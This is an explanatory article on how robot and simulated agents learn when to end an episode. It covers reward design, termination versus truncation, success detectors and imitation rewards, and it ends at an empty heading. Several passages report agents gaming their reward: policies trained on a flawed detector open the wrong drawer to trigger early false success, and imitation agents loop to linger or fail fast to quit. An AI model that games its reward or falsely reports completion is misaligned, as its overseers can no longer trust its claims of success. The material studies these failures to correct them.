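# How embodied agents learn when to stop

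## What it means for an agent to end its own episode

An embodied agent is a robot, or a simulated body in a virtual environment, that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them by moving. Most tasks people give these agents have an end, such as when the gripper holds the cup or the robot is in the kitchen, after which further movement can only waste time or undo the work. A machine on an assembly line can stop after a fixed sequence of motions. But an agent that has learned its behaviour and works in rooms its designers never saw often has to decide for itself whether the task is complete, using the same imperfect camera images that guide its movements.

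Researchers mostly describe the decision to stop in terms from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible.

### Reward, return and value

In this framework, the agent receives an observation of its environment at each discrete time step and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent chooses according to its policy, which maps each state to an action or to a probability for every available action. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network. The designers specify what the agent should achieve by choosing the reward, such as 1 for a closed drawer and 0 for everything else.

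Since an action can pay off much later, training aims at the return, which is the sum of all rewards from the present step onwards. A discount factor, written γ and set between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward according to its distance in time:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 adds 0.81 to the return if it arrives on the third step, but only 0.39 if it arrives on the tenth. The agent therefore gains by finishing early, even without a time penalty. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, also interprets discounting by γ as assuming a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction will end at the next step. A discount factor of 0.99 thus corresponds to a 1% chance of ending at each step.

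The value of a state is the return the agent can expect on average if it starts there and follows its policy. The value of an action is the expected return after taking that action and following the policy from then on. A state's value also equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows. Many learning algorithms use this relation to correct their estimate for one state from their estimate for the next. This is called bootstrapping, and it lets them learn without waiting for the attempt to end.

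An episode is one attempt at a task, from the starting state to the point where the agent stops acting. The return is defined as an infinite sum, but an episode is finite, so the theory adds an absorbing state. The agent enters this state when the episode ends, never leaves it, and receives a reward of zero at every step there. Rewards of 1, 1, 1 become the endless sequence 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, ..., which has the same sum. An agent that ends its own episode therefore forgoes any rewards, and avoids any penalties, that it would have received by continuing.

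### Four ways for an episode to end

An agent that can end its own episode has a stop action, which ends the attempt, alongside its movement actions. *AlphaNav* (Karim, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical benchmark in which a simulated robot follows written directions through a building. The robot can move forward by 0.25 metres, turn by 15 degrees, or stop, and an episode succeeds only if the robot stops within 3 metres of the goal.

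Alternatively, the environment can end the episode by running a check. A simulator holds the true position of every object, so it can end the episode as soon as the robot enters the right room. It can also check for failure. In *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024), an episode ends when any part of the simulated humanoid other than its feet touches the floor. Such checks are convenient for training, but they make the task easier than it looks. In *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) advised against ending an episode automatically when the agent comes close to its goal, because the agent may stumble upon the goal without recognising it. Their first recommendation was to give the agent a "done" action and judge its position when it takes that action, not at an earlier, more favourable moment. *ObjectNav Revisited*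 (2020) later made the stop action one of the conditions of success in object searches, and called this condition intentionality.

*Bayesian Relational Memory for Semantic Visual Navigation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives an idea of how much the simulator's check for success raises scores. Agents had up to 1,000 steps to find a room of a given type, such as a kitchen, in houses absent from the training data. With the check, the best agent succeeded in 41.1% of episodes. When it had to end the episode itself in a correct room, its success rate fell to 17.3%. An agent that moved at random scored 13.0% with the check and 1.8% without it, so a fair part of any score under the check reflects wandering. The size of the drop also depends on the room-type classifier that decided when to stop, and a better classifier would presumably have made the drop smaller.

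An episode can also end at a time limit, which is 500 actions in the building benchmark. *Answering Without Arriving* (2026), a study of agents that move through a scene to answer questions about it, sets each episode's limit at three times the length of the reference solution. Its environment also checks for stuck agents, ending an episode after eight consecutive steps without a change of position.

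Finally, a person may interrupt the agent, which means stopping or overriding it while it is acting, for example by pressing an emergency button or taking over the controls. The person may have seen a danger that appears neither in the agent's observations nor in the reward. Interruptions matter more once a robot leaves the simulator, because the environment's success check is usually no longer available. In a real kitchen, no program has access to the true position of the cup.

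### Termination and truncation

All these endings look alike in the recording of an episode, because the data just stop. A learning algorithm still needs an assumption about what would have come next. An ending that training treats as final is called termination, and no reward counts after it. Truncation is treated as only a cut in the recording, so the value of the next state still counts.

The difference comes down to one term. After each step the algorithm computes a target y and moves its estimate of the previous state's value towards that target. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, set out the two cases, where r is the reward just received, s′ the state just reached, and v(s′) the current estimate of its value:

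- at a termination, y = r
- at a truncation, as at any ordinary step, y = r + γ·v(s′)

Suppose that the last reward was 0, the estimated value of the state reached is 0.80, and γ is 0.99. The target is 0 if the programmer labels the ending a termination and 0.79 if the label is truncation. The choice of label can therefore determine whether the same final step lowers the algorithm's estimate for a promising state or confirms it.

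*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024), the paper on a standard software library for training environments, illustrates the effect with a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the best policy may cross the line so fast that the car would crash immediately afterwards, because the learner counts no rewards or penalties after the finish. If the finish is a truncation, the learner has reason to drive as though the race continued, which is safer but slower.

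Pardo and colleagues found both kinds of behaviour in experiments. In a small grid world, one goal gave a reward of 50 and another gave 20, each move reduced the reward by 1, and every episode stopped after three steps. An agent that treated the time limit as a termination learned to head for the nearest goal, while one that treated it as a truncation learned to head for the more valuable goal from everywhere, although no episode was long enough to cross the whole grid. They also trained a simulated one-legged robot, the Hopper, in episodes of only 200 steps. With truncation handled properly, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. When the limit was a real part of the task and the agent received the remaining time as an input, the Hopper learned to throw itself forward at the last moment and fall, which gained some distance without losing any reward.

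Programmers have often confused termination with truncation. The Gym library, Gymnasium's predecessor, long returned a single flag called "done" for every ending. According to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, an article on why the library changed, only one of the top four search results for tutorials on a standard algorithm handled the distinction correctly in July 2022. Newer versions return two separate flags. Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* shows that this requires only a small change to the learning code. The code now leaves out the next state's value when "terminated" is true, instead of whenever "done" is true. *Jaxnasium* (2026), a library for the same purpose, keeps the two flags. Because its environments restart automatically, it also saves the last observation of each episode, which an algorithm needs to estimate the next state's value after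 a truncation.

A stop action and an environment's success check normally count as terminations. A time limit counts as a truncation unless the task itself has a fixed length. Towers and colleagues describe truncation as ending an episode because of time, but the Farama Foundation's article also includes any other condition outside the task's definition, such as a robot leaving its assigned area. Pardo and colleagues likewise extend their method to any early ending that the task did not cause. An interruption by a person counts as a truncation under this wider definition. Designers can instead label an emergency stop as a termination, but this affects the agent's learning quite differently, as a later section explains. A benchmark that requires a stop action scores a timed-out episode as a failure whichever label the training used.

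### The stopping rule

With these definitions the ideal decision is short to state. An agent should stop when the value of stopping is at least the value of going on. A stop action is a termination, so the value of stopping is just the expected reward for the stop itself. The value of going on is the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, on the assumption that the agent will face the same choice there and again take the better side of it:

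v(s) = the larger of [expected reward for stopping in s] and [r + γ·v(s′), averaged over the possible next states]

Suppose a robot searching for a kitchen earns a reward of 1 for a right stop and 0 for a wrong one, with no discounting. It is 70% sure that it has arrived, so stopping now has an expected reward of 0.70. Looking around twice more would raise its chance of a right stop to 90%, but each look subtracts 0.05 from the reward. The expected reward for looking first is therefore 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, so the robot should look.

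The better choice depends on the penalty for each look, the discount factor and the penalty for a wrong stop. If each look carries a penalty of 0.10, the two options are worth the same, and the robot stops under the rule. Discounting also favours stopping early: with γ = 0.9 and the original penalty of 0.05 per look, looking twice is worth only about 0.63. A penalty for wrong stops favours looking. If a wrong stop gives a reward of −1 instead of 0, then without discounting, stopping now is worth 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, while looking twice is worth 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.70.

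The agent also has to consider more than the next step. If the first look alone raised the robot's chance only to 74%, then looking once and stopping would be worth 0.69, slightly less than stopping immediately. An agent that compared only these two options would stop and miss the gain from the second look. The formula therefore uses the value of the next state, which accounts for everything that may follow, rather than just the reward for stopping one step later.

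### Why agents find it hard to learn

A trained agent has to estimate the figures of 70% and 90% from lopsided data. An episode contains many steps where the agent should continue and often only one where it should stop. If stopping is right in one of 25 decisions, a classifier that never outputs "stop" is correct 96% of the time but completes no tasks.

The usual remedy is to give the rare positive examples more weight. Karim and colleagues weight them by the ratio of negative to positive labels. They also label every position within 2 metres of the goal as positive, which yields more positive examples than labelling only the endpoint. This weighting inflates the network's output probabilities. With a weight of 24, a raw output of 90% corresponds to a real probability of about 27%, and the AlphaNav controller corrects for this shift before it compares the output with its stopping threshold.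 *SEES* (2026) describes a robot manipulation system that adjusts the weight for positive examples during training, keeping it between 1 and 50.

Learning by trial and error is also difficult because an untrained agent stops at random. One action set in the recommendations by Anderson and colleagues has five actions: forward, backward, turn right, turn left and terminate. An agent that picks uniformly among them ends its episode after five steps on average and has roughly a one in 800 chance of lasting 30 steps. It will hardly ever see the goal, so it has little chance to learn when stopping is right.

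Nor can the agent take a stop back. An agent that fails to stop at the right place may have another chance one step later, provided that it has not moved on too far, whereas a false stop settles the episode. Small error rates therefore accumulate. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the relevant formula in a neighbouring setting, where a small network decides at successive checkpoints whether a language model should break off its reasoning and act. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of stopping at each checkpoint, given that the agent has got that far, then the probability of first stopping at checkpoint t is

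qₜ = pₜ × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₜ₋₁)

because a stop at t presupposes a decision to wait at every checkpoint before it. The same product shows what happens to a robot that has not yet reached its goal and has a 2% chance of a false stop at each decision. It survives 30 decisions with probability 0.98³⁰, or about 0.55. Around 45% of episodes end wrongly, although the stopping decision is right 98% of the time. To keep the total below 5%, the false-stop rate per decision would have to be under 0.2%.

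Thirty decisions is realistic for one episode. AlphaNav's episodes take 25.8 decisions on average on the building benchmark, with a median of 16, and 43.9 on a second benchmark with longer instructions. At a 2% error rate per decision, an agent would lose about 28% of 16-decision episodes and about 59% of 44-decision episodes, so it does worse on longer routes even if its stopping component is unchanged.

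The calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent, but in practice they are not. A robot that mistakes a utility room for a kitchen will probably do so again half a metre further on, while in another house it may never make the mistake. Clustered errors spoil fewer episodes than the formula predicts for the same average rate. They also make it less effective to require repeated evidence. Wu and colleagues accept a room label only if the classifier's score stays at 0.9 or above for three consecutive steps. If errors were independent, a 2% false-alarm rate would fall to 0.0008% for any given run of three. Three nearly identical camera images offer much less protection than that, and the filter can cause an agent to walk past a goal that it sees only briefly.

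### Where the decision comes from

Designers have put the stopping decision in different parts of the agent. The simplest design makes stopping one of the policy's actions, alongside "forward" and "turn left", so that one training process covers both moving and stopping. Another uses the policy only for movement and adds a separate classifier that judges from the current observation whether the task is complete. Wu and colleagues compared the two and found that the separate classifier worked much better. AlphaNav falls between these designs because it computes its stop probability in a dedicated output layer that shares the rest of the network with the steering layers.

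Some systems learn a termination probability, an estimate of how likely an episode or sub-task is to end at a given state or action. SEES adds this output to a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to motor commands. It freezes the existing network and trains only the added part, which gives a termination probability for each action in a planned sequence. The humanoid controller mentioned earlier instead estimates the probability that the environment will end the episode because of a fall, and its planner gives less weight to imagined rewards after a likely fall. Systems can also use a similar probability to end a sub-task and switch to the next skill without ending the episode.

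Agents built on language models can end an episode with a written report. Unlike a bare stop action, which shows only that the agent has finished acting, a report can be true or false. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), the agent must state an object's final condition, such as whether a device is on or off, and an evaluator compares the statement with the simulator's hidden state.

### Names for the failures

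A premature stop occurs when the agent ends the episode before the task is done. A missed stop occurs when the agent keeps acting after the task is done, perhaps until the time limit or until it has spoiled the result. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines a closely related pair of errors for software agents based on language models, but there an agent misses its stop if it continues after producing its final answer. One can find that error from the transcript alone, but finding a robot's missed stop requires inspecting the world.

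False completion means that the agent declares the task done, or acts as if it were, when it is not. It often coincides with a premature stop, but an agent can also falsely declare one stage of a task done and carry on to the next.

Two further failures come from the reward. Quitting means stopping too early because stopping yields more reward than continuing, which can happen when each step is penalized. Lingering means delaying the end of the episode because each further step adds reward. In a video, a robot that quits halfway down a corridor looks the same as one that stops there because it has mistaken the corridor for the kitchen, but the two need different fixes. Better perception may help the mistaken robot. The quitting robot would stop just as early with perfect vision, because stopping there would still earn it more reward.

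## A grasping robot that learned when to finish

*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) describes an early case of a real robot with a learned stop action. Seven industrial arms at Google learned to pick objects out of a bin, each with one camera looking over its shoulder. Most grasping systems of the time chose a grasp point, planned a path to it and carried out the plan, so an attempt ended when the plan did. These robots instead chose a new movement at every step, for up to 20 steps. They could push objects apart, let go of a badly held object and try again, or follow a ball that rolled away. They therefore also had to decide when to end an attempt.

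At each step the robot chose an action with eight components. Three gave the change in the gripper's position, two encoded its rotation, one opened the gripper, one closed it, and one, written e, ended the episode. A neural network called a Q-function estimated the value of any candidate action from the camera image, the gripper's height and whether it was open or closed. The robot sampled 64 candidates, fitted a bell curve to the best six, sampled again from that curve and took the best result. It stopped whenever the best candidate had e switched on. This is the stopping rule from the previous section, with learned estimates in place of true values.

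### From a scripted rule to a learned stop

Kalashnikov and colleagues began with a scripted rule that ended the episode when the gripper was closed, more than 0.13 metres up, and commanded to rise further. The rule doesn't use the camera image, so in their pseudocode an empty gripper on its way up also satisfies it. They worried that such a rule fits only one task and might bias what the robot learns.

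The reward came from a test after each episode. The arm moved out of view, the camera took a picture, the arm dropped whatever it held into the bin, and the camera took another. If the two pictures differed enough, the robot had been holding something and earned a reward of 1. For the learned stop, Kalashnikov and colleagues also required the gripper to be above a height threshold when the robot stopped.

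Without that condition, the robot could close its fingers around an object on the bin floor and stop there. A weak grasp looks much like a firm one at that point, but the object tends to fall out of a weak grasp during the lift. If the robot stops after the object falls, the failed episode ends with the gripper closed and raised, exactly as in a success, but without the object. The network has to use the image to tell the two apart, which makes this failure a much more useful negative example than a stop on the bin floor.

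The data also had to contain wrong stops. In the later stages of data collection, the robot took a random action 20% of the time. Of these actions, 75% moved the gripper, 17% opened or closed it and 8% ended the episode. Random stops therefore occurred in 1.6% of steps. A ten-step episode had about a 15% chance of containing one, so most episodes could still reach the lifting phase. Random movement alone would have produced too few rewards to learn from, so a scripted routine collected the first data. It lowered the gripper at a random spot, closed it and raised it again, and succeeded 15–30% of the time.

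Each step before the end subtracted 0.05 from the reward, to encourage quick grasps. In a real-robot test with camera images as the only input, this penalty raised the success rate from 53% to 63%. It could also have encouraged the robot to quit, since stopping with an empty gripper gives a reward of 0 and avoids all further penalties. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Kalashnikov and colleagues used, a grasp that needs five more steps before the stop is worth attempting only if its chance of success exceeds about 35%, or about 93% if it needs ten. Yet the failures they describe are mostly slipped toys and objects stuck in corners, not robots that gave up. The network's design may have helped prevent this, because its output always lay between 0 and 1, so it could never rate continuing as worse than stopping with nothing.

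### How much the learned stop gained

Kalashnikov and colleagues compared the two ways of stopping on real robots and in simulation. The table gives the share of successful grasps.

| Setting | Scripted stop | Learned stop |
|---|---|---|
| Real robots, recorded data only | 81% | 87% |
| Real robots, after fine-tuning | 95% | 96% |
| Simulation, 300,000 training steps | 75% | 67% |
| Simulation, 1 million training steps | 95% | 94% |

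"Recorded data only" means that the network learned off-policy, from 580,000 grasps that earlier policies made. Fine-tuning added new grasps by the current policy, about 28,000 for the best system.

In the standard test, each of the seven robots made 102 attempts, for a total of 714. If every real-robot figure comes from that many attempts, the final gap of one point is about seven grasps, and two equally good policies could easily differ by that much. The reward test was also imperfect, as three of the 28 failures recorded for the 96% policy were good grasps that the picture comparison had missed.

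The six-point gap before fine-tuning is about three times its standard error, so it is probably not due to luck in the test grasps. One plausible reason for the gap is that the learned stop let the robot go back down after an empty lift, whereas the scripted rule could end the attempt there. Fine-tuning made the grasps more reliable, so there were fewer empty lifts to recover from. In simulation, however, the learned stop was eight points behind early in training, presumably because the network had one more thing to learn, and it had only just caught up by the end.

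### Whether the robot understood its goal

Kalashnikov and colleagues argued from these results that a learned stop makes tasks easier to set up and forces a policy to "truly understand the goal of the task". The results give some support to the first claim, because the robot learned to stop without a hand-written rule and grasped about as well as it did with one. But the designers had to choose a height threshold in both versions, first for the stopping rule and then for the reward.

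The claim about understanding is much weaker. A policy that never had to judge whether it was finished still succeeded 95% of the time, so whatever the learned stop taught the robot about its goal made little difference to its grasping. We also cannot tell from the success rate what the stop depended on. The network received the gripper's height and status as inputs, so it could have learned something close to the scripted rule plus a check that an object was visible. A better test would count premature and missed stops separately, or include objects that look held but are not.

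Many of the failed grasps in the standard test involved a soft toy octopus. The robot would lift it by its legs and end the episode when the camera showed the toy hanging from the gripper. As the arm then rose further, the octopus slipped out, and the attempt counted as a failure. Kalashnikov and colleagues did not regard this as a limitation of the method, since they could have ended episodes at a greater height.

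The reward gave the robot little reason to check its grip. Suppose the robot is 90% sure of its grasp, and lifting one more step would always reveal a weak one. Stopping now is worth 0.90. Lifting first incurs a penalty of 0.05 and multiplies later rewards by 0.9. Even if a fresh attempt after a slip were worth 0.6, lifting first would be worth only 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6) − 0.05, or about 0.81. A robot with perfect estimates would therefore stop at once and lose the octopus one time in ten. So the failure doesn't prove that the policy learned its task badly, because even a well-trained policy would check its grip only when the reward made checking worthwhile.

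### What later robots did

Google's researchers continued to train robots to learn when to stop for some years. In *RT-1*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained a network to carry out written instructions with a mobile robot in office kitchens. The network outputs seven values for the arm, three for the base, and a mode that determines whether to control the arm, control the base, or terminate. The robot acts three times a second until the network outputs "terminate" or the robot reaches a step limit.

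This network learned its terminate mode by imitation, from about 130,000 successful human demonstrations. Training made the demonstrator's action at each step more probable. The demonstrations included the points where people stopped but no failed stops, so the network had nothing like the raised, empty gripper to learn from. It succeeded on 97% of the instructions it had trained on, a figure that covers moving and stopping together.

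*Q-Transformer* (Chebotar, Vuong and colleagues, 2023) returned to reinforcement learning and to failed examples, using 38,000 successful demonstrations and 20,000 failed attempts that robots had collected on their own. The policy had an eighth action dimension for ending the episode, and it received the success reward only if it used this dimension. Because the method estimates a value for each dimension in turn, the decision to stop had its own value estimate.

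More recent reinforcement learning for robot arms has mostly dropped the stop action. In *TwinRL* (2026), an action consists of a movement, a rotation and a gripper setting, and an attempt ends on success or at a time limit. In *Beyond Action Residuals*, Yu, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained policies that output only target positions and orientations for the gripper. A person watched every attempt and supplied the reward, and attempts ended on success, on a failure beyond recovery or at a time limit. For one task, putting banknotes into a wallet, this meant watching 949 attempts over 12.5 hours. In navigation, by contrast, *VISOR* (2026) and *MOON* (2026) both use reinforcement learning to train policies with a stop action. Many VLAs have no stop output at all, which a later section discusses.

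Evaluations can miss a robot's failure to stop when its task is done. *SOLE-R1* (2026) counts an attempt as successful if the robot meets the success condition at any step, so a robot that closed a drawer and then pulled it open again would pass.

### Success detectors

For policies without a stop action, designers often train a success detector, a separate classifier like the one that recognised rooms for Wu and colleagues' navigation agents. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a person steers the robot for about five minutes per task to collect some 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier trained on these images is usually more than 95% accurate and supplies the reward. The policy itself can only move the arm and open, close or hold the gripper. *PAKT* (2026) uses the same method for four assembly tasks and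 gives a reward of 1 whenever the classifier's output exceeds 0.85. If a detector like this also ends the episode, the chance that a false alarm will have ended it early grows with each step, as it does with a policy's false stops.

Yes-or-no success seems harder to learn than progress. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict how many steps remain until the goal. The reward is the drop in that prediction from one step to the next, so a move that cuts it from 12 steps to 9 gives a reward of 3, and dropping the object usually gives a negative reward. The episode ends when the prediction becomes very small. Without this cutoff, much of the data would show a robot resting after it had finished. A frozen copy of the model makes the predictions, so further training of the policy cannot shift the standard for success. Ghasemipour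 and colleagues found using the predicted step count much more reliable than adding a yes-or-no success classifier to the training. *RoboReward* (2026) reports a similar result for rewards. Policies learned almost as well from a learned progress score as from the simulator's true signal, but significantly worse from a learned success score.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) combined predictions of progress and success in one model for many tasks and robots. The model learned to detect success from recordings in which only the last frame counted as success. Some operators had kept recording after the task was done, so Liang and colleagues inspected ten recordings from each data source to find where the task ended. During reinforcement learning, the reward at each step is −1 plus the predicted progress, which lies between 0 and 1. Once the predicted probability of success exceeds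 0.6, the −1 is replaced by 0 for that step and the episode ends.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a serious weakness in this arrangement. Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, but sometimes opened the upper one instead. In 4,464 recorded attempts, the detector signalled success in 73.4% of the real successes and 89.4% of the wrong-drawer failures. It also fired earlier for the wrong drawer, on average at step 236 of 300, compared with step 295 for real successes. Since no step before the end can give a reward above zero, an early false completion can bring more total reward than a late success.

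Luo and colleagues then trained policies on this reward. Success rose by 5.7 percentage points from 17.2%, but wrong-drawer failures rose by 11.1 points from 14.1%, so the policies failed this way slightly more often than they succeeded. Training on the simulator's own success check raised success by 14.5 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. The simulated episodes always ran for the full 300 steps, and the detector's ending was used only to calculate the reward, so the extra wrong-drawer failures came from what the policies learned rather than from movements being cut short.

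Luo and colleagues tried correcting the detector's final success score by rendering each attempt again with the unnamed objects back in their starting positions. In the new images the upper drawer had never moved, and the average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19. Training on the corrected score raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, about the same as training with the simulator's check. The method relies on the simulator's record of where every object was, so a robot training in a real kitchen would need another way to reconstruct the scene.

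## Imitation rewards that teach an agent to linger or to quit

A success detector learns from labelled examples of finished and unfinished tasks. In adversarial imitation learning, people supply only demonstrations, and a classifier trained alongside the policy scores each step by how closely it resembles the demonstrator's behaviour. Designers don't have to write a reward function by hand, but they still choose the formula that converts the score into a reward. That formula can affect when the agent stops more than the demonstrations do.

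### How a score becomes a reward

The best-known method is Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. It alternates between training two networks, a policy that acts in the environment and a discriminator that judges its steps. Given a single step, meaning a state and an action, the discriminator estimates the probability D that the step came from the expert's recordings rather than from the policy. The policy then trains by reinforcement learning to earn higher scores from the discriminator. Once the policy behaves exactly like the expert, the discriminator can do no better than output D = 1/2 for every step.

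Two formulas for the reward are common:

- −log(1 − D), which is 0 at D = 0 and grows without limit as D approaches 1
- log(D), which is 0 at D = 1 and falls without limit as D approaches 0

The rewards −log(1 − D) and log(D) both increase with D, so in episodes of fixed length both favour expert-like steps. When episodes can end early, the sign of the reward also matters, because the absorbing state usually has a reward of zero, as the code counts no reward after the episode ends. Since −log(1 − D) is never negative, ending the episode can only lose reward, which leads the agent to linger. Since log(D) is never positive, ending the episode avoids further negative rewards, which leads the agent to quit. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, called these effects survival bias and termination bias.

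The problem also occurs outside imitation learning. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) points out that a value of zero after an episode ends is too low when all rewards are positive and too high when all are negative.

### Why a detour can beat the expert's path

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed the lingering problem with three states: a start s₁, a middle state s₂ and a goal. The expert goes from s₁ to s₂ and then to the goal. A second policy goes from s₁ to s₂, back to s₁, to s₂ again, and then to the goal.

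If the discriminator sees equally many steps from both, its best output for a step is the step's share of the expert's data, divided by the sum of its shares in the expert's and the policy's data. The expert takes two steps per episode and the looping policy takes four, which gives these values:

| Step | Share of expert's steps | Share of policy's steps | D | −ln(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ to s₂ | 1/2 | 2/4 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
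| s₂ back to s₁ | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| s₂ to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.099 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are:

- expert's path: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78
- path with a loop: 0.693 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 = 2.44

The policy earns more by going round the loop once than by copying the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues give the two positive rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. Changing the base multiplies both returns by the same factor, so looping still earns more.

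Further training of the discriminator raises the reward for finishing, because the more the policy loops, the rarer its goal steps become and the higher D rises for them. But at this discount factor, finishing beats another loop only if the goal step's reward is about 50 times that of the step from s₁ to s₂. That means a reward of about 34, for which 1 − D would have to fall to roughly 10⁻¹⁵. Perfect imitation would not last either, because with D = 1/2 on both of the expert's steps, the expert's path is worth 1.38 and the loop 2.05, even if the step back still earns nothing. Lowering the discount factor below about 0.73 would make the direct path better for the rewards in the table, but it would also make distant goals nearly worthless.

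### The arithmetic of quitting

With log(D), the three-state agent has no reason to loop, because the goal is the only way out and every extra step lowers the return. But if the episode can also end in failure, the agent may learn to fail quickly. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the policy's clumsy steps. Suppose it gives each one D = 0.1, a reward of −2.3. Fifty more steps would total about −91 after discounting. Falling over immediately might get D = 0.01, but the return would be higher, at −4.6, because no further penalties follow.

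A per-step penalty in a hand-written reward has the same effect. Suppose a robot has a 30% chance of earning a reward of 1 after ten steps, and each step subtracts 0.05. Without discounting, the expected return from continuing is 0.3 × 1 − 10 × 0.05 = −0.2, while stopping immediately returns 0. The robot should stop here, as it should at any chance of success below 50%.

A penalty for stopping without success can change this, but only if it exceeds 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, because the robot also receives the penalty in the 70% of attempts that fail.

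A positive reward at every step can teach an agent to linger. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 0.05 per step forever is worth 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5. A robot that can earn this by hovering near its goal gains by finishing only if the completion reward is greater than 5.

### A learned reward for the absorbing state

To fix this, Kostrikov and colleagues let the discriminator in their algorithm, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), score the absorbing state too. They add an input to the state that is 0 before the episode ends and 1 afterwards, and they set all other inputs to 0 after the end. They then add a step from the absorbing state to itself to every finished episode, both the expert's and the agent's. The discriminator learns from these steps how typical it is of the expert to have finished.

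In the three-state example, suppose the absorbing state has D = 1/2, since expert and policy both end up there, and the other rewards stay as before. Each step in the absorbing state now gives a reward of 0.693, for a total of 69.3. The expert's path reaches that state two steps sooner than the loop does, so its return is 69.7, compared with 69.0 for the loop, whose extra reward no longer makes up for the delay.

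The formula r/(1 − γ) gives the total value of an absorbing state directly, where r is the reward per step in that state and γ is the discount factor. Kostrikov and colleagues found using it much less stable than learning the value step by step. *LS-IQ* (2023) still uses the formula in a related imitation method, setting r to the highest reward for absorbing states in the expert's data and to the lowest for those in the policy's data.

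To measure the bias, Kostrikov and colleagues trained the simulated Hopper with a discriminator that always output 0.5. Every step earned the same positive reward, so the agent could only learn to keep the episode going. It still reached about a third of the expert's score without demonstrations, and did better than behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's actions directly. A good score on the Hopper is therefore weak evidence that an imitation method has learned anything from the expert.

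They also simulated a robot arm that had to reach a given block, or push one block against another, in as few steps as possible. People demonstrated the tasks in virtual reality. With −log(1 − D) and no reward for the absorbing state, the agent failed completely despite 600 demonstrations, while DAC soon learned to imitate them. DAC also needed about a tenth as many interactions with the environment as earlier methods, but that gain came from reusing old data, not from how it handles the end of an episode.

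### Neutral rewards

Jena and colleagues proposed keeping the absorbing state's reward at zero and changing only the reward for ordinary steps, to log(D) − log(1 − D). This "neutral" reward is positive when D is above 1/2 and negative when it is below. In the three-state example, it gives 0 for the first step, 0.69 for the step to the goal and a strongly negative reward for the step back, so looping earns less than going to the goal.

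Their argument assumes an ideal discriminator that gives R for every expert action and −R for every other action. One step from the goal, an agent can earn R by finishing. If it instead alternates between wrong and right steps forever, it gets −R + γR − γ²R + …, or about −0.5R at a discount factor of 0.99. Under a reward that is never negative, the wrong steps would earn 0 instead of −R, and the same alternation would be worth about 50R. Jena and colleagues calculate that, under this second reward, alternating beats finishing whenever the discount factor exceeds 0.618.

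This formula works less well with real discriminators. Kostrikov and colleagues had already criticised its use in an earlier method, AIRL, because the discriminator can tell an untrained policy from the expert so easily that most rewards start out negative, and agents learn to end episodes early. If a policy imitates the expert perfectly, D = 1/2 and the reward is zero at every step, so finishing earns no more than waiting. DAC's published algorithm uses the same formula but adds the learned reward for the absorbing state. It instead assumes that all endings are alike, since every finished episode enters the same absorbing state.

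To test this, Jena and colleagues used five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode early. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode. In DistShift, the agent must cross a room where touching lava also ends the episode. The agents had no stop action. The table gives success rates.

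| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log(D) | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| log(0.5), no demonstrations | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| DAC | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The agents trained with −log(1 − D) ran to the time limit, so survival bias was severe here. Agents given a constant negative reward solved Empty every time, and termination bias alone was enough because ending the episode there means succeeding. DAC's 26% in GoToDoor is close to what opening doors at random would achieve. Its discriminator can penalise the single step that opens a wrong door, but the long series of rewards afterwards is the same for every door.

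The case for neutral rewards over log(D) is less clear. Each figure comes from 60 trials, 20 for each of three training runs, so the gap in GoToDoor is two or three trials. Jena and colleagues also tested their own version of DAC, which, unlike the original, did not reuse old data.

### Tests that hide the bias

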